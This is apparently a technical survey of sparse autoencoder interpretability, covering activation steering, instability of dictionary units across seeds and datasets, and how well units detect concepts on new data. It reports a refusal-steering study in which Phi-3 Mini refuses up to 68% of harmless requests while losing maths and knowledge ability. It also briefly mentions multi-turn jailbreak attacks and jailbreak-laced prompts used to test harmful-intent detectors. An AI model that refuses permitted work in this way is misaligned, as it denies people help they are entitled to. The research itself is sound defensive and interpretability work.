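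| α | Probe success | Error from the ideal result | Error with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.011 | 1.530 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.020 | 1.531 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.056 | 1.533 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0.118 | 1.537 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.206 | 1.544 |

The error rose almost nineteenfold, while the probe's success rate stayed at 100%. Steering was still useful, since even the largest error was about 13% of the error with no edit.

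At α = 1, the highest class occurs only with high values of u₁ in the training data. Removing the class from the code therefore also removes much of the information about u₁. The decoder probably fills in a value typical of the new class, which changes u₁ along with the concept. Similarly, if all the legal texts in a dataset were formal, turning a casual message into a legal one might also make it formal, and the edit would still count as a success under a probe for legal text.

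### What a probe for the target can miss

A probe can confirm that an edited activation looks like an example of the target concept, but not that the edit preserved everything else or that the model can still use the activation.

Both problems appear in Simai and colleagues' experiments on toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B. After they added a steering vector, a probe classified 99.4% of toxic activations as non-toxic, compared with 79.5% after mean matching, a gentler method. The steering vector looks clearly better on this measure alone, but it also reduced another probe's accuracy at identifying the prompt's topic from 52.0% to 40.1%, while mean matching reduced it only to 47.9%.

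Replacing activations with the decoder's output also looked successful, with 92.9% of toxic activations classified as non-toxic. But when the researchers did this throughout text generation, the output became unusable. Its perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the original label caused similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error, not the change of concept. Adding only the difference between the two decoded versions to the original activation mostly avoided this damage.

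A steering test therefore needs probes for concepts that should stay the same, as well as a check of the text. These are still less exact than the simulation's error measure, because nobody knows exactly what a real model's activation would have been if only one concept had changed. Pairs of sentences that differ in a single concept would be a reasonable substitute, and a grammar like Mueller and colleagues' can produce them.

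### Costs to general ability

Some side effects involve the model's abilities rather than another concept. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They looked for units that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and found fewer than 100 candidates in an SAE on layer 6. They chose the unit that increased refusals most consistently when amplified and clamped it to 10 or 12, keeping the reconstruction error.

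The table compares this with the unsteered model and with a system prompt advising the model to consider safety. All figures are percentages. WildGuard and XSTest contain both harmful and harmless requests. In Crescendo, an attacker tries to extract harmful answers over several turns. MMLU tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether answers repeat common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

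| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, WildGuard | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Successful attacks, Crescendo | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Harmless requests refused, WildGuard | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
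| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Clamping made the model safer by both measures, but with the unit clamped at 12, the model solved fewer than half as many maths problems as before. The model never refused a benchmark question, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal units may be entangled with general abilities. The size of the edit may also matter, since clamping forces the unit to a high value even on a maths problem where it would normally be inactive. The system prompt barely affected the three accuracy scores and stopped more Crescendo attacks, although it caused more refusals of harmless requests on XSTest.

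Steering the output language seems to do less damage. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for units in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B that were more active in one language than in five others. They scaled each unit's direction by that difference in activity and added it to the activations.

In a translation test with five target languages, steering produced the right language in about 92% of cases, compared with about 97% when the prompt named the language. But the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was about 12 for steering and 32 for prompting. Zwirner and colleagues found that the steered translations were largely correct, but that the models kept writing afterwards. One French translation, for example, ends in a long string of 2s. They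 based this finding on individual examples and did not rescore the translations without the extra text, so it is unclear how much of the gap the extra text explains.

They also gave Llama-3.1-8B English passages and questions that it had to answer in another language, with 100 questions per language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the right language, followed by the percentage of those that were correct.

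| Method | German | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 36 / 75 | 29 / 62 | 20 / 65 |
| Steering | 38 / 71 | 80 / 55 | 82 / 58 |
| Both | 84 / 71 | 95 / 67 | 96 / 57 |

Steering was much better than prompting at producing Spanish and Chinese, and combining the two worked best in all three languages. Among answers in the right language, steered answers were correct 4 to 7 percentage points less often than prompted ones. This difference could be due to chance, because prompting produced only 20 to 36 such answers per language. The researchers also reported the best of several units for each language, which favours steering.

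### Better units, weaker edits and conditional steering

These side effects might come from choosing the wrong units. Arad and colleagues improved steering by selecting units with a strong effect on the output, but they measured only the target and the quality of the text, not other concepts. Mueller and colleagues chose units by their estimated effect on the final-layer probe and did check for side effects. This method generally produced much larger changes in the target concepts, but selectivity was slightly lower. A unit with a large effect on its target may also have large effects on other concepts.

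*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives evidence that the units most correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it, and suggests adding related units with similar directions. This fits Mueller and colleagues' finding that concepts are spread over many units. Adding units could make steering more effective, but may also bring more side effects. Choosing units by selectivity would be more direct, but again requires labels for the concepts that should stay the same.

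Weaker edits reduce side effects, but they also reduce the intended effect. If both are proportional to the edit's strength, weakening it doesn't change selectivity. O'Brien and colleagues found that Phi-3 Mini's responses mostly began to change only at clamp values above 10, while raising the clamp from 10 to 12 lowered its MMLU score by another 23 points. That leaves little room for a setting that is both effective and harmless. In the language experiments, halving the strength sharply reduced both accuracy in the target language and BLEU.

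The right strength also differs between units. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that it depends partly on how close a unit's direction is to others in the dictionary, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value. This could reduce the number of strengths a researcher has to test. However, the relationship was weaker in deep layers. On Qwen3-8B, closeness predicted which units could steer at all, but not how strong an edit those units needed.

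Conditional steering applies an edit only when a detector flags the input. O'Brien and colleagues mention it as an earlier proposal for limiting the damage from refusal steering. It would leave a maths problem alone unless the detector mistook it for a harmful request. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of GSM8K problems, and those problems were otherwise typical, accuracy would fall from 82.5% to about 80%, rather than to the 35.6% that results from steering on every problem. The safety gain would also depend on the detector, because harmful requests it missed would get no extra protection.

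Conditional steering doesn't make the edit itself more selective. This may not matter much for refusals, since a model doesn't need its maths skills to turn down a harmful request. It matters more for making answers to maths questions more polite, because the edit then has to be active while the model works out the answer.

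## Why a decomposition depends on its probing dataset

Conditional steering limits the damage only if its detector works on the inputs users send, which may be very different from the data researchers used to build it. Concept units raise the same problem, because the data they are later used on may differ from the probing dataset. This difference is called a distribution shift, and a property of a decomposition transfers if it still holds on the new data.

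### Four properties that can transfer separately

"The units transfer" can mean any of the following.

- **Reconstruction:** the decomposition still rebuilds activations about as accurately as before.
- **Detection:** a unit still fires when its named concept is present.
- **Meaning:** when a unit fires, the named concept is still the reason.
- **Steering:** changing a unit still affects the output in the same way.

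Detecting every instance of something is easy to confuse with detecting only that thing. A smoke alarm moved from a bedroom to a kitchen still sounds at every fire, but it also sounds for toast, so it is no longer a reliable sign of fire.

DUNE, the neuron-splitting method, guarantees reconstruction on any data, but its dog subunit can respond to a violin. An SAE can have the opposite problem. Suppose it has only two units, dogs along (1, 0, 0) and oceans along (0, 1, 0), and a new picture of a dog beside a violin has the activation (2, 0, 4). The SAE returns (2, 0, 0), which represents the dog correctly but loses 80% of the activation's squared length.

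A unit can keep detecting the same thing on new data while its activity loses its original meaning. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) describes a unit in a GPT-2 SAE that responds to French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia, the unit fires on a large share of the text. It still responds to French words, but its activity no longer indicates a borrowed phrase.

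How well a unit steers can differ from how well it detects its concept. Adding αd to an activation doesn't use the encoder, so the edit may keep working on data where the encoder detects the concept incorrectly. A unit that detects its concept reliably may also never have steered well, like the "primary" unit that Arad and colleagues tested.

### The argument that units belong to the model

One could object that none of this should matter much. A model has the same weights whatever text it reads, so if the units are the model's own concepts, they should hold on any data. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

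1. The model builds its activations from one fixed set of concept directions.
2. An SAE finds that set, and not one of many other sets that would rebuild the activations about as well.
3. The probing dataset doesn't affect which of the directions the SAE finds.
4. A unit that fires for a concept on the probing dataset fires for the same concept elsewhere.

The fixed weights support only the first of these. The dictionary comes from activations, and activations depend on the data.

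### Whether there is one fixed set of concepts

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the strongest defence of a fixed set. They assume that every activation equals Az, where A is a dictionary with M columns and z has at most K nonzero entries, or active units. They also require any small group of columns to be distinct enough that z can be recovered from Az. They prove that if the inputs cover enough combinations of concepts, no other dictionary of this kind rebuilds every activation exactly with the same M and K. No such dictionary can do so with fewer active units per input either, and one with fewer columns needs at least 2K active units on some inputs. So if a model has concepts of this kind, they are not an arbitrary choice among many.

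The theorem can't show that a model has disentangled concept units. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that fit poorly with the idea that each concept has its own single direction. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and some concepts differ from others in magnitude instead of direction.

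Hindupur and colleagues also argue that the design of an SAE limits which concepts it can find. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A Top-K SAE activates a fixed number of units, which suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. In their experiments on artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that broke these assumptions. They designed SpADE, one of the SAE types in Mueller and colleagues' grammar experiment, to find some of the concepts that other SAEs miss. Two researchers with the same model and data could therefore end up with different lists of concepts by choosing different SAEs.

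### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Even the same design gives different units from one run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only an SAE's random initial weights. To compare two runs, they paired each unit in one with a unit in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles). They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

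By this definition, two SAEs with about 131,000 units each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their units. Two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. In nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's units had no counterpart in any other run.

Some of the unshared units were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). The unit matched with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and quite a different description. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run finds.

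Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that a suitable design and careful training give much more consistent units. Their best SAEs on Pythia-160M used Top-K and reached a consistency of about 0.80. This figure isn't comparable with the 30% because it is the average similarity of all matched pairs, not the share of pairs above a threshold. It also uses only the decoder directions and comes from a smaller dictionary, whose settings they chose to maximize consistency. Still, about 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which suggests real agreement.

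The two papers disagree about which SAE design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs than with Top-K ones, but Song and colleagues found the reverse after tuning each type separately. So some of the instability probably comes from how people train SAEs and can be reduced.

Training doesn't easily fix the instability of units that rarely fire. In Song and colleagues' Top-K SAEs, units that fired on more than about 27,000 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.96 across runs. The rarest units, which fired on at most 2.4 tokens per million, averaged 0.51. How often a concept appears depends on the dataset, so the same concept could get a stable unit from one collection of text and an unstable one, or none, from another.

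Even with the same dictionary, two runs can activate different units, since the same directions can often reconstruct an activation in several ways. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), two Top-K runs on Pythia-160M had an average dictionary similarity of 0.81, but of the units active on a token in either run, only about 40% were active in both. With 40 active units per run, that is about 23 shared units. Allowing negative unit values raised the overlap to 63%.

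Nelson and colleagues also prove that two runs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the active units if reconstruction is accurate enough and the directions that occur together are sufficiently distinct. But this guarantee covers only the distribution on which they trained the SAEs. In new data, units that never fired together before may do so, and the proof doesn't cover those combinations.

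### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs recovered a fixed list of units, a larger SAE should keep the units of a smaller one and add to them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using SAEs of 768 to 98,304 units on GPT-2 Small. They added units from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a unit improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the unit duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and the researchers could use it to replace its counterparts there.

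They found both kinds. Some of the duplicates were narrower versions of a unit in the smaller SAE, which is known as feature splitting. Others resembled several units at once, as if those units had merged.

The sparsity penalty can favour merging concepts into one unit. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can cover them with six units, and a blue square then activates two. An SAE with nine units can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but none of its units represents a colour or shape alone. Leask and colleagues found apparent cases of this in a real SAE. For example, the direction of its "Einstein" unit breaks down into parts that include "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

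Units that merge concepts are a particular problem for transfer to new data. If a probing dataset contained only red octagons and blue squares, one unit for each colour-shape pair would describe every example perfectly. A blue octagon would then partly activate both units or activate neither, even though the model represents both its colour and its shape.

A dictionary's units may never stabilise, however large it grows. The sparsity penalty favours a single unit pointing at an activation over two units in other directions. Dorrell points out that, with no limit on the number of units, one optimal solution therefore gives every activation its own unit. That dictionary would just list the data, without identifying which concepts the model uses.

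Peng and colleagues get a more hopeful result. They predict that as SAEs get larger, they first find the concepts most common in their training data and then keep them. On two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 units had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 units. They also found broad units that disappeared at medium sizes and came back at larger ones. One of these, for words beginning with "a", no longer disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more active units, so splitting may partly result from too strict a limit on active units.

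The two theories are compatible because Peng and colleagues consider only dictionaries with sufficiently distinct directions, which normally rules out a separate unit for every activation. In practice, 70% of the units persisted, which is good evidence that many are more than accidents of dictionary size. The other 30% did not, and the result may not carry over to the internal layers of a model that generates text.

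### Changing only the dataset

The most direct test is to train two SAEs with the same setup on different datasets and compare the results. In late 2024, researchers did this with Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one SAE on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 units, used the same layer and settings, and were trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers also formatted the Pile texts as chats, so that the datasets differed mostly in content.

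On general measures, each SAE did somewhat better on its own kind of data:

| SAE fitted to | Tested on | Variance explained | Active units per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 57 |
| Web text | Chat | 75.4% | 75 |
| Web text | Web text | 80.8% | 63 |
| Chat | Web text | 74.2% | 71 |

A loss of about six points seems tolerable. The researchers then examined a concept that matters for safety, the model's refusal of harmful requests. Earlier work had found a direction for refusal by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. This gave the researchers a known target, which SAE research usually lacks.

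They first passed the harmful and harmless requests through each SAE and recomputed the direction from the reconstructions. The chat SAE's version was clearly closer to the original. They then rebuilt the direction from a limited number of units, choosing those whose average values differed most between the two kinds of request and fitting the best weights for them. It took more than 32 units from the web-text SAE to beat a single unit from the chat SAE.

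The units also differed in what they responded to. Of the chat SAE's top three, two fired at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless ones. One of the web-text SAE's top three also fired at the end of harmless requests, but the other two fired mainly at the end of the assistant's answers and on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. The web-text SAE's closest single match to the refusal direction seemed to represent harm in general, since it fired on words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared. In a steering test on 100 harmful requests, the chat SAE's best unit had a larger effect on refusals than the web-text SAE's.

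The researchers suspect that rarity is the reason. Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose a unit for harmful requests lowers the loss by 2 whenever it fires, and a unit for some detail of chemistry lowers it by 0.1. In web text, the harmful-request unit might fire once in 10 million tokens and the chemistry unit once in 10,000. Averaged over all tokens, the chemistry unit would then lower the loss 50 times as much. In chat data, harmful requests might come up once in 10,000 tokens. If the chemistry unit fired as often as before, the harmful-request unit would now lower the loss 20 times as much as the chemistry unit. An SAE with room for only one of them would therefore keep the chemistry unit if trained on the web text and the harmful-request unit if trained on the chat data, even though the model is the same.

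The choice of data also mattered more than the choice of model for reconstructing the refusal direction. The researchers fitted SAEs to the base model, the version that had not yet been trained as a chatbot. An SAE fitted to the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one fitted to the chat model's own activations on web text.

The study covers only one small model. It also uses only one SAE per dataset, so some of the difference may have come from the random seed. A gap of more than 32 units to one seems too large for the seed alone to explain, but I'd want to see the result repeated with several seeds before relying on the exact number.

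Peng and colleagues found evidence that at least partly contradicts this. They trained SAEs with 16,384 units on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between any two collections, 26% to 59% of the directions matched at the same threshold of 0.7. With principal component analysis, at most 15% matched, and the share was mostly close to zero. Some of the mismatch between SAEs probably comes from retraining rather than the data, since retraining on the same data also changes the units.

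That is a lot of agreement for separately trained dictionaries, but the theory behind it guarantees a match only for concepts that are common in both datasets. It also requires every pair of concepts to sometimes occur apart, with an adjusted version for nested concepts. So even on the most favourable account, a concept that is rare in the probing dataset and common in later data may have no unit.

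### Why a unit should not fire only alongside another

The data also determine which units can exist side by side. Suppose an SAE has a unit for dogs, with direction d₁, and a unit for labradors, with direction d₂, both of length 1. Every labrador is a dog, so whenever the labrador unit has a value v above zero, the dog unit also has some value u above zero. Together they contribute ud₁ + vd₂. For any small positive number ε, the same sum can be written as

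ud₁ + vd₂ = (u − εv)d₁ + v(d₂ + εd₁).

This tilts the labrador direction slightly towards the dog direction and lowers the dog unit's value to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same. If ℓ is the length of d₂ + εd₁, scaling the new direction back to length 1 changes the labrador unit's value from v to ℓv. The total of the two values therefore changes by

v(ℓ − 1 − ε).

The penalty falls because the length of a sum is less than the sum of the lengths (1 + ε) unless the two directions are identical. The error doesn't rise, so the original dictionary wasn't optimal.

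Suppose the dog unit has direction (1, 0) and the labrador unit has direction (0, 1). A labrador at (3, 4) then has values 3 and 4, a total of 7. Setting ε to 0.75 changes the labrador unit's direction to (0.6, 0.8). The labrador unit then has the value 5 and the dog unit drops to zero, so the total falls to 5. The SAE now has a "dog" unit that doesn't activate on labradors, which researchers call feature absorption. Dorrell attributes both this and feature splitting to the training objective. The model itself may still represent labradors as dogs.

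The trick fails if the labrador unit sometimes fires while the dog unit is off. There u is zero, and the dog unit would need the value −εv, which an SAE doesn't allow. One could raise the dog unit's value on every input and let the offset b cancel the effect, but that increases the penalty everywhere. Let m be the labrador unit's average value over all inputs, M its highest value while the dog unit is off, and θ the angle between the two directions. For small ε, the tilt saves about εm(1 − cos θ) per input and the correction costs εM. The pair can therefore survive in an optimal dictionary only if

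M/m ≥ 1 − cos θ.

If one unit fires only alongside the other, M is zero and the condition fails at every angle except zero. Otherwise the condition is easy to meet. For example, a unit that fires on 1% of tokens with a value of 5 averages 0.05 across all tokens. If the two directions are at right angles, it is enough for that unit to have a value of 0.05 or more on one token where the other unit is off.

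Dorrell's general condition covers many units at once. Each unit's value is first scaled by dividing it by that unit's average. For any given unit, the list of 1 − cos θ values between it and the other units must then be a weighted average of the patterns of scaled values from the inputs on which the given unit is off.

### Where units from web text stop fitting

This condition is about which units fire together, not the model's weights, so a dictionary can meet it on one dataset and break it on another. Dorrell tested this with a public SAE of 24,576 units, fitted to layer 8 of GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

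On about 65,000 tokens of the same kind of text, roughly 3,700 units were active often enough to test, and none of their 14 million pairs broke the condition. No pairs broke it on English Wikipedia either, but some did on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code. Larger sets of units showed a similar trend. Dorrell's score for these sets must not exceed 1. For sets of 100 units, the median score was 0.19 to 0.26 on the four English collections, 0.60 on German and 0.57 on French. On code, some sets scored above 1.

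In the failing pairs, the units for foreign words and the units for points of English grammar, such as "as" and "like", almost never fired together on web text. One grammar unit was active 2,129 times, and the foreign-word unit was off for 2,115 of those. On French text, the foreign-word unit fired so widely that the grammar unit was never active without it.

A second test checks whether the reconstruction error follows a pattern that an existing unit could easily have captured. If it does, the dictionary isn't optimal for that data. A score of up to 1 passes. French and German scored 0.19 to 0.35, the same range as web text, so they passed this test despite failing the test of pairs. Code scored 1.0 to 1.9 across SAEs of different sizes.

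Passing both tests doesn't prove that a dictionary transfers. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to layer 7 instead of layer 8, the share of variance it failed to reconstruct rose from 14% to 30%, but no pair broke the condition. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and they come from an idealised version of the problem that ignores the limits of a real encoder. Checking them requires no labels, so they are a convenient warning sign.

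The clearest change of meaning was in Python code. On web text, one unit fired on islands and beaches, as in "Sapelo Island", another fired on stray spaces, and the two never fired together. In Python, the island unit fired inside nested indentation, and only where the stray-space unit was also active. The island unit resembles the BERT neuron that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, but it came from a method designed to avoid such mixtures.

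The test doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself uses one direction for both islands and indentation or whether the SAE's encoder wrongly activates the "island" unit on code. Either way, someone who relied on the label and zeroed that unit would alter the model's activations throughout a Python file that mentions no island.

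## Whether units still detect their concepts on new data

The island unit that fired on indentation in Python code shows that a unit's meaning can change on new data, but one case doesn't show how common the problem is or how much it matters to someone who uses units as detectors. Researchers can use labelled datasets to measure this and to compare units with the obvious alternative, a probe trained on the model's raw activations, which may also fail on new data.

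### How to test a unit fairly

The standard test starts with one labelled dataset. A researcher finds the unit whose values best separate the examples with the concept from those without it, then fits two numbers, g and h, that turn the unit's value into a prediction:

score = gzᵢ + h.

The researcher then freezes the unit and both numbers and measures how well they detect the concept in other datasets. The researcher applies the same procedure to a probe on the raw activation, with score w·x + h.

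*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests several units together by training a classifier on the k units whose average values differ most between the two groups.

Both methods should get the same labelled examples. A one-unit detector uses labels to choose its unit from a large dictionary, even though it may look almost unsupervised because it has only two fitted numbers. Suppose 131,072 units each fired at random on half of all inputs. With ten labelled examples, about 128 units would match all ten labels by chance.

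Testing a single unit can show whether the dictionary has one entry for the concept, while testing a classifier that uses every unit shows whether the dictionary as a whole preserves the information. Trying ten units on the new dataset and reporting only the best would be unfair, because a user without labels for that dataset couldn't make the same choice.

AUROC measures whether a unit still separates examples with the concept from the others on new data, while accuracy at a frozen threshold measures whether the detector works there without adjustment. Suppose a unit has the value 10 on examples with the concept and 2 on the others, so the researcher sets the threshold at 6. On a new dataset, the values are 5 and 1. The unit still ranks every example with the concept above the others, so its AUROC is 1, but the frozen threshold flags nothing. If half of the examples contain the concept,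 accuracy is 50%.

### Recognising questions that have no answer

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran this test on answerability, or whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They used five datasets in which questions can be unanswerable for different reasons.

| Dataset | Test examples | Why a question is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
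| SQuAD | 1,800 | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| IDK | 484 | A short passage leaves out a detail, such as where an arrest took place |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes/no question comes with a passage from a similar example |
| Equation | 2,000 | The equation contains a variable without a value |
| Celebrity | 600 | The question asks the age of a made-up person |

The search for units used 2,000 other SQuAD examples. It covered Gemma Scope SAEs fitted to layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, each with about 131,000 units. On new SQuAD questions, the best units in layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for the probe.

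Heindrich and colleagues report that the units' performance on datasets other than SQuAD ranged from almost random to better than the probe. Several units and the probe did well on equations. A few of the top units matched the probe on IDK, but the units did badly on BoolQ. On celebrities, some units did fairly well while the probe did badly. Results in layer 20 were generally worse.

Despite the poor results, the SAE did have useful units. When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found a unit for each one with over 80% accuracy. In layer 20, the good units for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those the SQuAD search had picked, so a user with labels only for SQuAD could not have found them.

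Another possibility is that the model has no single concept of answerability. Detecting that a variable has no value and failing to recognise a person's name could be quite different computations. If so, even a perfect dictionary might not have one unit for both, and the same problem would affect a probe trained on SQuAD.

Combining up to five units improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single unit. Searching on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made the results considerably worse, possibly because BoolQ contains only one kind of unanswerable question. Ten probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar weights, yet their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely.

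These detectors were somewhat more flexible than ordinary SAE units. The main results use each unit's value before the SAE sets low values to zero, so a detector could use differences between inputs on which the unit doesn't fire. With the values after that step, the search found fewer useful units, but the overall pattern was the same.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE units could detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a detector that used only a few meaningful units to work well on new data, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

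The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get the model to comply. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to perform an innocent task on it, such as counting the words. The new data came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

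A probe on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar data and about 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE unit couldn't fit the training data. About 20 units together fit it and also did well on held-out examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the new data.

Because the SAEs had been trained on general text, the team also trained them further on chat data. This closed about half the gap to the probe, and sometimes a single unit nearly matched the probe. However, the probe's score was already almost perfect, so an SAE could hardly have beaten it.

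A further test suggests that the SAE's reconstruction loses information needed for detection on new data, even when it seems good enough on familiar data. The researchers trained one probe on the raw activations and another on the reconstructions. With the original SAE, the reconstruction probe scored 0.0018 lower than the raw-activation probe on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on the new data. After the chat training, the differences were 0.0024 and 0.039.

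SAE units helped the team clean its data. One of the units that best separated the original datasets seemed to respond to question marks. It could separate them because Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably also helped the raw probe, since the probe could otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

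Kantamneni and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks on Gemma-2-9B, starting with 113 datasets. They asked whether someone who uses validation data to choose among five other kinds of classifier would do better with SAE detectors as an additional option. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE detector was chosen on 14 datasets, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding the option didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either.

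Eight of the tasks had a version with shifted data. Three changed the language of the text, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder examples of grammatical errors and logical entailment. Validation data from the original task can't show which method will transfer, so the researchers directly compared one SAE detector with logistic regression on the raw activations. The SAE detector often did worse on the shifted data.

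Irrelevant units were part of the cause. The top eight units for detecting the phrase "living room" included one that an automatic description linked to scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the eight by relevance and kept only the most relevant. AUROC on the shifted data rose by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for entailment. For a third task, recognising politicians, the paper reports a gain of 0.077 but concludes that all eight units are necessary, so it's unclear whether keeping only one unit helped or hurt.

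### Results that favour SAE units

A 2024 Anthropic study had a more favourable result for detecting requests related to biological weapons. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE units had a slight advantage because the researchers could take each unit's highest value anywhere in the prompt before training the classifier. A detector that uses only the last token might miss a dangerous detail near the beginning.

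Heindrich and colleagues add that the Anthropic units could generalise well to other languages in some settings, but the SAE classifiers were also more brittle. Their accuracy could fall when the data used for the model, the SAE and the classifier differed in format. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that taking the highest values sometimes beat probes that read a single token, but did not consistently beat probes that could learn which tokens to attend to.

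Stronger evidence for transfer comes from images. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, fitted SAEs to the image encoders DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, using ImageNet. They trained one linear classifier on each encoder's original output and another on all of its SAE's unit values. Each cell in the table gives the two classifiers' accuracy in per cent, first with the original output and then with the SAE's unit values.

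| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Artistic renditions | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

With DINOv2, the SAE improved accuracy on three of the four shifted collections, including a gain of 3.6 points on the difficult photographs. But it lost almost 9 points on artistic renditions, which lowered the four-collection average from 67.6% to 66.7%. The SAE improved accuracy on two collections with CLIP and on none with ResNet. Olson and colleagues suggest that ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet and its features were less general.

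The SAE classifier's gains probably came at least partly from sparsity, not just from having eight times as many inputs as the original classifier. SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty gave about the same results as the original output.

The size of the gains is less certain because the researchers used the same training settings for every classifier and say that more tuning might improve the baseline. Tuning mattered in the language experiments. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team as the 113-dataset study, describes how early gains for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

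### Rejecting the unfamiliar and covering a new concept

A good score on new data can mean several things. A detector that never fires rejects every unfamiliar input, but it also misses the concept on familiar data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, distinguish three outcomes:

- **Exclusion:** the detector rejects unfamiliar inputs that don't contain its concept.
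- **Retention:** it remains accurate on familiar inputs.
- **Coverage:** it finds all the examples of a concept that was missing from the SAE's training data.

They use groups of SAE units as detectors. A group detects its concept in an input only if every unit in the group is active. Adding a unit can therefore remove false alarms, but it can also cause the group to miss real examples. Their F1 score combines precision P (the share of flagged inputs that contain the concept) with recall R (the share of inputs with the concept that the group flags):

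F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

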